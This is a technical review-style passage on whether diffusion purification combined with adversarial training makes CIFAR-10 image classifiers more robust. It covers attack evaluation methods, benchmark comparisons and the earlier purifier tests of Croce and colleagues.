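# Combining diffusion purification with adversarial training

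## Adversarial training, diffusion purification and the ways to combine them

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Such networks can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Two of the best-studied defences are adversarial training and diffusion purification. Adversarial training makes the classifier itself more resistant by training it on attacked images. Diffusion purification leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, to remove the attack from each image before it is classified.

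Adversarial training changes the classifier and diffusion purification changes its input, so it seems natural to use both, and several research groups have built such hybrids. It is hard to establish whether a hybrid resists attack better than the stronger of its two defences alone, largely because these systems are hard to attack properly.

### Adversarial examples

CIFAR-10, the usual test bed, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The most common attack limit is ℓ∞ 8/255, which lets the attacker change each number by at most 8. A person still sees the same object after these changes. A standard classifier, trained only on ordinary images, typically classifies about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. *Evaluating the Adversarial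 Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.0% accuracy for one such classifier under this attack limit.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the usual definition of an adversarial example for an image x, which is an image x′ that is close to x but that the classifier gets wrong. What counts as close depends on the measure. An ℓ∞ limit caps the largest single change, an ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, and an ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes. For example, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to shift by 8/255, which gives a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the commonly used ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

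Clean accuracy is the share of images a system classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share under a stated attack. A classifier is robust on an image only if it withstands every permitted change, but a test covers only the changes the attack finds. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a high score can result from a weak attack as well as from a good defence.

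Most work on hybrids assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the classifier's architecture and weights, the weights of any purifier in front of it, and the whole procedure that connects them. If the defence uses random noise, the attacker knows the noise distribution but not the values the defence will draw.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training (AT) puts the attacker into the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems. For a training set of n images they come to:

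$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

θ stands for the classifier's weights, x_i for the i-th image, y_i for its correct label and δ_i for the attacker's change to the image. The loss L is large when the classifier gives the correct label little probability. 𝒮 is the set of permitted changes, for instance every δ with no entry larger than 8/255 in magnitude. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the permitted change that most increases the current classifier's loss on each image. The sum, divided by n, averages this worst-case loss over the images, and the outer minimum represents the trainer, who chooses weights that keep the average low. The formula reduces to ordinary training if every δ_i is fixed at zero.

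Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is also the basic attack for testing defences. PGD starts from a random point within the limit. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips whatever has left the permitted range:

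$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the clipping operation. Training on CIFAR-10 used 7 steps of size 2 on the 0–255 scale, with a total limit of 8, and generated new attacks throughout. Each weight update therefore needed seven extra gradient computations.

Adversarial training can fail if the inner attack is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a one-step attack and a large limit, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that attack produces and had no robustness against PGD. The choice of 𝒮 also matters, because training covers only the changes in 𝒮. A robust classifier (one that has been through adversarial training) often does badly against unseen attacks, meaning types of attack not included in its training.

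### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During its training, a fixed schedule adds Gaussian noise to clean images over many steps, typically 1,000, and a network learns to predict the noise. The noising half needs no network and has a simple closed form, so one can jump from an image x straight to step t:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

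ᾱ_t sets the balance between image and noise. It is the product of (1 − β_s) over all steps s up to t, where β_s is the noise variance added at step s. In the usual schedule, β rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, so ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence called DiffPure. It noises an image, attacked or not, to a chosen step t*. It then runs the denoiser from t* back to zero, with a little fresh randomness at each step, and passes the result to the classifier. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, they noise the image a tenth of the way along the schedule, to about step 100 of 1,000, where ᾱ is about 0.90. The formula then gives 0.95 times the image plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so on the 0–255 scale this standard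 deviation is roughly 41. That is about five times the largest change the attacker may make to any value, but the outline of a cat mostly survives because it is spread over hundreds of pixels.

The choice of t* is a compromise, because too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much may lead the denoiser to return a plausible picture of something else. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise grows. They also prove an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original, and this bound grows with t*.

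The diffusion model is trained without attacked images or the classifier, so one purifier can in principle protect any classifier against any small attack. *Keep It Real* (2025), a paper on purification by image compression, states that purifiers "should work independently" of any robustness the classifier has, an expectation that hybrids test.

### Attacking the purifier and the classifier together

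The deployed system computes f(g(x)), where g is the purifier and f is the classifier, so an attacker needs a change δ that makes f(g(x + δ)) wrong. If the attacker computes δ from f alone, δ is tuned to an image that f never receives, because g first adds noise to the image and reconstructs it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such classifier-only attacks as easy to defend against. A serious attack follows the gradient through both g and f. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that this kind of attack mainly affects the diffusion model, shifting its outputs towards images that f gets wrong.

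Randomness is one obstacle because the purifier draws new noise on each run, and the gradient from a single run depends on that run's noise. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over several runs, often 20, before each step of the attack. PGD with this averaging is called PGD+EOT.

The other obstacle is the length of the computation. The denoiser may call its network dozens of times, and the memory needed for an exact gradient grows with the number of calls. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which avoids this problem. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards but replaces it with a simpler function, usually the identity function, when computing gradients. This approximation is reasonable for a light filter with g(x) ≈ x, but poor for dozens of denoising steps that redraw the fine detail of an image.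 Wang and colleagues class BPDA as ineffective against diffusion purifiers.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, recommend PGD+EOT with gradients through the full defence or, if that takes too much memory, through a substitute with fewer denoising steps. They used 200 attack steps with 20 runs per step, or 4,000 gradient computations per image. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purifier, adopted the same numbers. In Lee and Kim's tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 81% under BPDA but 47% under PGD+EOT.

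*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, one attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack has become the standard test for deterministic classifiers, partly because it needs no tuning. Croce and Hein also ran a version for randomised defences that averages 20 gradients, but diffusion purifiers pose further problems. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failures against them to gradients that vanish or explode over the long computation, high memory use and the amount of randomness. Lee and Kim also found AutoAttack weaker than PGD+EOT against DiffPure.

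A test that purifies each attacked image only once can overstate robustness, even with a strong attack. An attacker can resubmit the same image until one random purification run fails. *DiffBreak* treats single-run testing as one of the two main reasons diffusion purification had looked robust.

### Where adversarial training can enter

The system f(g(x)) has two sets of weights, and a hybrid can train either or both of them on attacks, or add a further network:

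- The classifier. The simplest hybrid puts an off-the-shelf purifier in front of an off-the-shelf robust classifier. A variant trains the classifier on the purifier's output, so that it gets used to purified images.
- The purifier. The classifier stays frozen while the purifier learns to turn attacked images into ones that the classifier gets right. For a diffusion model, one can instead alter the denoising task so that it includes attacks.
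- Both, trained together or trained apart and then joined.
- A separate guide. The diffusion model stays as it is, and an additional robust network steers each denoising step through its gradients.

The computation required explains much of this variety. Full adversarial training of a diffusion purifier means attacking the entire denoising chain for every training image. With 7 attack steps and, say, 50 denoising steps, each image needs 350 forward and 350 backward passes through the network before the weights are updated. Lin, Tao and colleagues consider this prohibitive in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024). They train a guide instead, because that doesn't require running the denoising chain.

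The simplest hybrid passes purified images to a robust classifier that was trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255 around a clean image. Purified images can differ from the clean original by more than 8/255, and in other ways, such as lost texture or slightly moved edges. The min-max objective covers only perturbations in 𝒮, so the classifier's robustness may not carry over to purified images.

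### A fair test of whether the gains add up

No public ranking settles how these defences compare. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that all competitive entries on RobustBench, the main leaderboard for robust classifiers, rely on adversarial training. But RobustBench's rules, as Croce and colleagues described them in 2022, exclude randomised models, including DiffPure and most related methods.

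Answering the question requires comparing a standard classifier and a robust classifier, each with and without the purifier, on the same images and under the same perturbation limit. Each of the four systems should face the strongest attack suited to it. For the two classifiers without a purifier, that is usually AutoAttack, and for the two systems with one, it is PGD+EOT through the purifier and classifier together. A purifier makes the gradient harder to compute, so under a fixed, poorly adapted attack, measured robust accuracy can rise while true robust accuracy stays the same or falls.

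The table shows three possible outcomes. All its numbers are invented; they stand for robust accuracy in percent.

| Outcome | Standard classifier | Standard + purifier | Robust classifier | Robust + purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Overlapping | 0 | 30 | 45 | 47 |
| Harmful | 0 | 30 | 45 | 38 |

In the additive case, the hybrid keeps both gains in full. In the overlapping case, the purifier mostly helps with images that the robust classifier would have classified correctly without it. In the harmful case, the purifier causes the robust classifier to make more errors than it prevents.

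Full addition is often impossible, since gains of 47 points from a purifier and 60 from a robust classifier would sum to more than 100%. A less demanding benchmark assumes that the purifier rescues the same share of misclassified images whichever classifier it is paired with. With the invented numbers, it would rescue 30% of the 55% that the robust classifier gets wrong, for a total of 61.5%. To be worthwhile for robustness, a hybrid must at least clearly beat the better of its two parts. A small lead may be noise, because many tests of purifiers use only 512 images to save computation, and near 50% accuracy a sample of that size has a standard error of about 2 points.

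Leaving out one of the four systems can reverse the conclusion. In the harmful row, someone who compared only the two systems with a purifier would see a rise from 30 to 38 and conclude that adversarial training had helped. Croce and Hein's results show a similar pattern for an older defence that masks part of the image and reconstructs it. The defence scored 18.2% alone and 26.3% with adversarial training, but in the same paper, the plain adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0% under the same limit. The networks differ, so this is not a clean four-way comparison, but that difference alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a gap of almost 18 points.

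Other early combinations also did badly. PixelDefend, a purifier built on an older kind of generative model, left a standard classifier with 9% robust accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack, and it did not improve an adversarially trained one. Adding thermometer encoding, which rewrites each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros, to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy from about 50% to 30%. Athalye and colleagues blame the weak attack used in its training. Croce and colleagues later tested nine defences that adapt to each image at test time, and four of them lowered the accuracy of an already robust classifier, in the worst case from 49.3% to 43.8%. None of those four used a diffusion model, so they give some reason to suspect diffusion hybrids, but little more.

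## How robust each defence is on its own

On CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, adversarial training is the stronger of the two defences. The best robust classifiers keep about 74% accuracy under attack. DiffPure with a standard classifier scored almost as high in its first tests, but better attacks have since reduced its accuracy to roughly 45%, and lower still if the attacker may submit the same image several times. At this limit, a hybrid should therefore be compared with its own robust classifier used alone. Purification does better than adversarial training against kinds of attack that the training did not cover.

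### DiffPure under better attacks

DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell from 81.40% to 45.83% across four evaluations, with no real change to the defence. BPDA gave 81.40%, Nie and colleagues' own test gave 71.29%, Lee and Kim's attack gave 51.13%, and *ADBM* reports 45.83% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step.

BPDA's figure is so high because its identity approximation fits diffusion purifiers badly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that blurring and JPEG compression left the structure of clean images mostly intact, whereas diffusion purifiers made large structured changes to them.

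Nie and colleagues computed gradients through the diffusion model with the adjoint method and fed them to AutoAttack. The adjoint method saves memory by solving a second differential equation instead of storing every denoising step, but its gradients are only as accurate as the numerical solver. Lee and Kim examined both choices on a smaller classifier, WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers deep and ten times the basic width). Under the same PGD+EOT attack, DiffPure scored 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with ordinary backpropagation through a shortened denoising chain. When they kept ordinary backpropagation but switched to AutoAttack, the score rose to 63.60%. Both choices had inflated the original result, the adjoint method more than AutoAttack.

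Lee and Kim's 51.13% is for a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, and their shortened chain was an approximation. The *ADBM* evaluation avoided this approximation with gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the others during the backward pass. This gives the exact gradient but takes more computation. Doubling the noise draws to 40 gave 45.64% and doubling the attack steps gave 46.16%, so more computation alone does not seem to strengthen this attack.

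These figures depend somewhat on the version of DiffPure. With a deterministic sampler called DDIM, which adds no fresh noise while denoising, *ADBM* reports about 42% robust accuracy for five denoising steps and 41% for a single step. Running the full chain of 100 steps adds a few points at most. Lee and Kim did better with a more elaborate purifier, which purified each image eight times, with less noise in the early rounds than in the later ones, and combined the predictions from ten such runs. It reached 56.88% with the larger classifier, well below the robust classifiers in their comparison.

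### Repeated attempts

All of those scores come from purifying each finished adversarial example once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of letting the attacker try again and also identifies a problem with EOT.

An attack that averages gradients over random purification runs works if the runs share a weakness. But if half the runs fail when the attacker brightens a patch of the image and the other half fail when the attacker darkens it, the average gradient is close to zero. Wang, Fu and colleagues prove that averaging does worse than attacking one group alone if the best attacks on the two groups are far enough apart. At each step, their attack estimates how likely each run is to belong to the largest group that a single change could fool, and weights the gradients accordingly. To save time, it backpropagates through one representative run instead of all ten.

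They tested 512 CIFAR-10 images with ten purification runs each. DiffPure's accuracy, averaged over the runs, was 42.54% under the new attack, compared with 52.73% under their version of PGD+EOT. The average is comparable to a single-run score and only about 3 points below the *ADBM* result, so the new attack's main advantage may be speed (it came close to its best result in about 20 steps). Requiring all ten runs to be correct lowered accuracy more, to 22.66%. Part of that drop is not due to the attack, since DiffPure classified only 76.56% of *unattacked* images correctly in all ten runs.

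Kassis and colleagues then found errors in the gradients used by earlier attacks, including *DiffHammer*. Some attacks averaged too few noise draws. Some probably recomputed the denoising steps at slightly wrong times because of rounding. Others left out the gradient through guidance, which uses the original image to steer the denoising. This last error can hide most of a defence's weakness. MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, had a reported robust accuracy of 92.67%. With the missing gradients restored, its robust accuracy fell to 25.78%, even when the defender took a majority vote over many purified copies.

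With corrected gradients, DiffPure scored 48.05% on a single run after only ten attack steps, on 256 test images. Three groups using quite different attacks put the single-run figure between about 42% and 48%, so it seems fairly settled.

The scores for repeated attempts are less settled because they depend heavily on how the test is run. Kassis and colleagues ran AutoAttack for up to 100 steps, checked ten purification runs at each step and stopped as soon as one run failed. Only 17.19% of images survived. This test is harsh because an image may have to survive up to 1,000 runs, and some of the failures probably come mostly from the randomness of purification rather than the attack. In a milder test with the smaller classifier, they attacked for 20 steps and then purified only the final image, 20 times. With DiffPure, 30.86% of images survived.

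Kassis and colleagues conclude that classifying a single purified copy is an unsound way to deploy the defence, because the defender can't control which noise it draws. They propose a majority vote over several copies. With ten copies, DiffPure kept 39.45%, which is no higher than the single-run scores. A vote helps with images that most runs classify correctly and hurts with images that most runs get wrong, so the two effects can cancel. Lee and Kim had similarly found that combining runs improved clean accuracy and left robust accuracy about the same. Voting still makes the answer change less between attempts, so an attacker gains less by resubmitting an image.

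### What the random noise contributes

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tried to separate how much protection comes from randomness and how much comes from the purifier's effect on the image. They first found that purification moves an attacked image further from the clean original. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance to the clean image rose from 1.077 before purification to 3.641 after it. The largest change to any single value rose from 0.031 (the attack limit of 8/255) to 0.316 (about 81/255). A robust classifier placed behind DiffPure therefore receives images that differ from the originals, at the worst pixel, by about ten times as much as its training allowed for.

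DiffPure moves the whole image a long way, and most of this movement is random, so an attacker can't predict its direction. Yuezhang and Wei found that varying the purifier's noise produced about 170 times as much variance in the output as varying the input within the attack limit. When they held the noise fixed, the purifier pulled nearby inputs together. The ℓ2 radius of a neighbourhood shrank from 1.004 to 0.241, about a quarter of the original, so an attacker will look for changes that shrink less than that.

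One experiment isolated the second effect by giving the attack the same noise draws that the test would use. Robust accuracy fell to 23.7%, from 71.9% under plain PGD and 59.3% under PGD+EOT with unknown draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes a similar experiment. Greater shrinkage predicts higher remaining robust accuracy. With 10 noising steps, differences shrank to 55% of their size and robust accuracy was 0.1%. With 150 steps, they shrank to 20% and robust accuracy was 35.3%.

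Yuezhang and Wei call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking, where the defence makes good attacks hard to find without removing them. As evidence, they report a correlation of only 0.17 between a PGD+EOT attack and the attack computed for the noise actually drawn. Whether to discount the rest depends on the attacker, though. The usual white-box attacker doesn't know the noise draws, so the randomness does protect against a single attempt, but this protection weakens with repeated attempts.

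A robust classifier might well tolerate what is left of an attack after purification has shrunk it. This would improve on purification alone, provided that the classifier can also cope with the large random shift that purification introduces.

### Adversarial training alone

The top model on RobustBench at ℓ∞ 8/255 has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Mądry and colleagues' original method has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same list, so adversarial training has gained almost 30 points since 2017.

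MeanSparse adds a feature-filtering step to the leading network and scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names it the most robust model. However, RobustBench also records a stronger attack, a version of PGD combined with BPDA, that lowers MeanSparse's score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. Bunzel's July 2026 survey of the RobustBench list found no entries newer than 2024, so the best unlisted model may be somewhat better.

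Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared RobustBench's models for this perturbation limit with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture, and the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. The ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best standard model of any architecture.

DiffPure also lowers clean accuracy. In the *ADBM* experiments, a standard WideResNet-70-16 classified 97.02% of clean images correctly on its own and 90.49% with DiffPure. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture reached 93.25%. At this attack limit, good adversarial training beats DiffPure on both clean and robust accuracy.

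### Diffusion models as a source of training images

Much of the recent progress in adversarial training also comes from diffusion models, but there they generate training data instead of purifying inputs. Adversarial training tends to overfit on a dataset as small as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. To reduce this, the trainer uses a diffusion model trained on those images to generate millions of new labelled ones, adds them to the real ones and runs adversarial training as usual. The diffusion model is not used after that, so classifying an image still takes one pass through one network, and there is no purifier to complicate the attack.

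Gowal and colleagues trained on 100 million generated images in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). RobustBench lists their WideResNet-70-16 at 66.10% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for a network of the same architecture that Gowal's group had trained a year earlier without extra data. The images may not explain the whole 9-point gain, because the two training recipes may differ in other ways. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used 50 million images from a newer diffusion model that generates more realistic images. They reached 70.69%, which was 4.58 points above the previous best. The current leader used 300 million generated images.

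In addition to supplying generated images, diffusion models can guide what the classifier learns internally. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* proposes aligning the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model during adversarial training, and reports consistent improvements across datasets.

Adversarial training on generated images makes it harder for a hybrid to show additive gains. A robust classifier trained on 50 million generated images has already learned much of what a diffusion model learned about CIFAR-10, so a diffusion purifier may add less to it than to a classifier trained only on real images.

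### Unseen attacks

Adversarial training is weak against attacks that differ from those used in training. *ADBM* compares defences on CIFAR-10 under the usual ℓ∞ limit, an ℓ2 limit of 1 and an ℓ1 limit of 12. All the classifiers are WideResNet-70-16 networks, and the robust one was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. The results are percentages, and those for DiffPure use its five-step version.

| System | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 1 | ℓ1 12 |
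|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 97.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues' robust classifier | 93.25 | 70.72 | 28.98 | 8.48 |
| Standard classifier with DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 60.8 | 44.3 |

The fall from 70.72% to 8.48% makes sense given what each limit permits. An ℓ1 limit of 12 lets the attacker turn four pixels from black to white, because each pixel has three values and each value moves by 1. Under the ℓ∞ limit, no value may move by more than about 3% of its range, so the classifier's training included no such change. Training against a different attack can partly fix this. A network that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained against ℓ2 attacks with a limit of about 0.5 reached 84.86% under that limit. But the defender has to choose the attack in advance. DiffPure doesn't require this choice, which probably explains why its scores are more even.

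DiffPure is not robust to an attack by Kassis and colleagues that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise does not easily drown out. The attack has no ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit, but it keeps the image below a threshold on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look to people. DiffPure kept 3.13% accuracy with the larger classifier, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a version of DiffPure under the same kind of attack. Adversarial training did not help, as Kassis and colleagues got 0.78% with an adversarially trained classifier.

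Purification looks much better if the attacker cannot compute gradients. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, *ADBM* reports results for three attacks that only query the system and one that transfers adversarial examples from an undefended classifier. DiffPure averaged 92.20% under these attacks, and a robust classifier from Wang, Pang and colleagues averaged 81.38%. These results also call for some caution, because purification's random outputs make it harder for an attacker using queries to tell which changes are working.

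### Comparing scores from different attacks

The best robust classifier's 73.71% is an AutoAttack score, while DiffPure's 45.83% is a PGD+EOT score. The *ADBM* comparison also uses AutoAttack for robust classifiers and PGD+EOT for purifiers. Lee and Kim's results show why using different attacks is reasonable and why the difference should be pointed out. They ran both kinds of attack on both defences, again with WideResNet-70-16 and the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Their robust classifier, from Gowal and colleagues' 2021 work, is deterministic, so PGD needs no averaging against it.

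| System | PGD or PGD+EOT (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | 69.03 | 66.10 |
| Standard classifier with DiffPure | 51.13 | 66.06 |

The two defences appear equally robust under AutoAttack but 18 points apart under PGD. Each measured score is an upper limit on the true one, so the best estimate for each defence is its lower score, which is 66.10% for one and 51.13% for the other.

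The comparison is still uneven, because AutoAttack makes four attempts at each image and the usual PGD+EOT test makes one. For ordinary adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, the best known attack lowers the score by at most 0.13 points more than AutoAttack does, although people may not have tried very hard to break some of them. DiffPure's score, however, has fallen 25 points since its first test. The true gap between the two defences is therefore probably larger than 15 points.

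RobustBench's larger corrections mostly concern models that add something to a network or alter its usual design. SODEF, for example, adds a differential-equation layer to a robust classifier. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples transferred from its base network lowered that to 64.20%, below the base network's own 66.56%. A hybrid with a diffusion purifier is more complicated than SODEF and also random, so an AutoAttack score is weak evidence that it improves on its robust classifier alone.

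## Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier

The simplest hybrid puts an existing purifier in front of an existing robust classifier and needs no new training. In the most careful tests of this setup on CIFAR-10, no purifier improved its classifier's robustness, and one reduced it by more than 5 points, but none of these purifiers were diffusion models. The few tests with generative purifiers reported gains, but their attacks were too weak to show whether such purifiers help.

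### Why the gains need not add

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for images close to a clean one. Suppose it has worked perfectly for some clean image x, so that the classifier f is right on every image within a distance ε of x. An attacker who may change x by at most ε then cannot fool f. With a purifier g in front, f no longer receives x + δ. It receives g(x + δ), which may be much further from x. By the triangle inequality:

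$$\|g(x+\delta)-x\| \;\le\; \|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\| \;+\; \|g(x)-x\|$$

The first term on the right is the part of the attack that survives purification, and the second is the purifier's error on the clean image. If they add up to at most ε, the classifier is still safe.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the classifier is correct on every image within ε = 8 of the clean image, on the 0–255 scale. If a purifier shrinks an attack of 8 to 2 and alters clean images by at most 5, its output stays within 7 of the clean image, so the classifier is correct. If a purifier shrinks the attack equally well but alters clean images by 20, its output can be 22 away. If a purifier leaves clean images unchanged but turns an attack of 8 into a change of 12, its output is 12 away. In the last two cases the classifier may be wrong, although it would have been correct without the purifier.

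A one-pixel image shows how the same purifier can both help and harm. Suppose the classifier labels every value below 110 a cat and every other value a dog, and the purifier replaces each value with the nearer of two typical ones, 98 for cats and 114 for dogs. The attacker may again move the value by 8.

Without the purifier, a cat at 100 is safe, because the attacker can only move it to 108, which the classifier still calls a cat. With the purifier, the attacker can move it to 107, which is closer to a typical dog at 114 than to a typical cat at 98, so the purifier moves it to 114. The purifier does protect a dog at 115, though. The attacker can move the dog down to 107, which the classifier alone would call a cat, but the purifier moves it back up to 114.

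A purifier can correct some of the classifier's errors on attacked images, but it can also cause errors on images the classifier would have gotten right. Robust accuracy rises only if the purifier corrects more errors than it causes, and that depends on the classifier. A standard classifier has about 0% robust accuracy, so a purifier can hardly lower it. If a classifier has 60% robust accuracy, the purifier can correct at most 40 images in 100 and could cause errors on the other 60. A purifier that adds 30 points to the standard classifier's robust accuracy could therefore lower that of the adversarially trained one.

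The distance condition is sufficient but not necessary. A robust classifier may well tolerate a purified image that is further than ε from the original, especially if most of the shift is random rather than chosen by the attacker. DiffPure changes the most affected pixel value by about 81, ten times the usual limit, so the classifier's training gives no particular reason to expect a hybrid with DiffPure to succeed, though it could still work.

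### Four purifiers tested on robust classifiers

Croce and colleagues compared robust classifiers with and without a purifier, using attacks suited to each system. Four of their nine defences clean the image before a robust classifier sees it. All four work by optimisation, which means that they take gradient steps on the pixels of each test image, but they pursue different goals:

- Hedge Defense, by Wu and colleagues, raises the classifier's loss for all ten classes at once. Wu and colleagues reasoned that wrongly classified images have steeper gradients, so they should lose their wrong label easily while correctly classified images barely change.
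- A purifier by Mao and colleagues adjusts the image until randomly altered views of it look alike to an auxiliary network and unlike views of other images. The auxiliary network works from the classifier's internal activations.
- AID-purifier, by Hwang and colleagues, uses a discriminator, a network that learns to tell attacked images from clean ones. It changes the image until the discriminator rates it as clean.
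- Anti-adversary, by Alfarra and colleagues, takes two steps that raise the classifier's confidence in whatever class it already predicts.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The last column is the time per image relative to the classifier alone.

| Purifier | Robust classifier alone | With purifier | With purifier, as first reported | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
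| Hedge Defense | 63.0 | 61.0 | 65.70 | 46× |
| Mao and colleagues | 59.4 | 58.4 | 63.83 | 407× |
| AID-purifier | 49.3 | 43.8 | 52.65 | 40× |
| Anti-adversary | 66.6 | 66.6 | 79.2 | 8× |

Croce and colleagues attacked the first three purifiers using a strong version of PGD with BPDA. When a purifier was random, they averaged gradients over several runs. BPDA suits these purifiers because they make only small changes to the image.

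Only AID-purifier was clearly harmful. It also lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, from 23.3% to 18.2%. The losses of 1 and 2 points are less certain because most of these tests used 1,000 images, where one point is only ten images. Hedge Defense lost 2 points on one classifier, but another stayed at 59.2% and a third barely changed, from 45.0% to 45.2%. It seems safest to conclude that Hedge Defense and Mao and colleagues' purifier did not help. The hybrids are harder to attack than their classifiers alone, so their measured scores probably overstate true robust accuracy by more than the classifiers' scores do.

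The distance argument may explain part of the Hedge Defense result. This purifier can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the same limit as the attacker's. The classifier can therefore receive an image that is 16/255 from the clean one, twice the distance covered in its training.

Croce and colleagues may have weakened Mao and colleagues' purifier when they tested it. The purifier compares each image with others in the same batch, and they had to cut the batch from 512 images to 50 to fit it on one graphics card. The smaller batch probably mattered little, because they nearly reproduced the original scores when they used it to repeat the original kind of attack (67.0% against 67.79%, and 63.9% against 63.83%). They also built a version of the purifier in which the attacker could not alter the comparison images, but it did no better than the classifier alone, even under the original, weaker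 kind of attack.

Anti-adversary cannot help even in principle, because it raises the classifier's confidence in its current answer without changing that answer, apart from rare rounding errors. It also flattens the loss, so gradient attacks have little gradient to use, which accounts for the reported 79.2% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues avoided this problem by using RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted class, with 10,000 queries per image. Robust accuracy was then 66.6% with or without the purifier. Adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone lowered it to 63.7% in both cases.

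Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, retested Anti-adversary on the robust classifier that Mao and colleagues had used. Under AutoAttack, the classifier's accuracy was 59.53% on its own and 58.70% with Anti-adversary. If the purifier really leaves every answer unchanged, any image that fools the hybrid also fools the classifier, so the lower figure is a better estimate for both systems and doesn't show that the purifier did harm. SODEF, which changes the network instead of purifying the image, scored 57.23% in the same test. On CIFAR-100, another robust classifier scored 31.08% on its own, 30.10% with Anti-adversary and 30.56% with SODEF.

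Singh and colleagues had some interest in low scores for these defences because they were comparing them with their own, but their results agree with the earlier ones. Their method removes the less robust directions from the classifier's last layer. It reached 60.72% on CIFAR-10 with no extra computation per image. This was a small gain, but none of the purifiers matched it, even with 8 to 407 times the computation.

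### How transferred attacks had shown gains

The original evaluations of Hedge Defense, AID-purifier and Mao and colleagues' purifier relied mostly on transferred attacks, in which the tester attacks the robust classifier alone and then feeds the resulting images to the hybrid. These attacks are weak because they don't account for the purifier. Croce and colleagues also found a problem with how AutoAttack, the usual source of these images, handles failed attacks.

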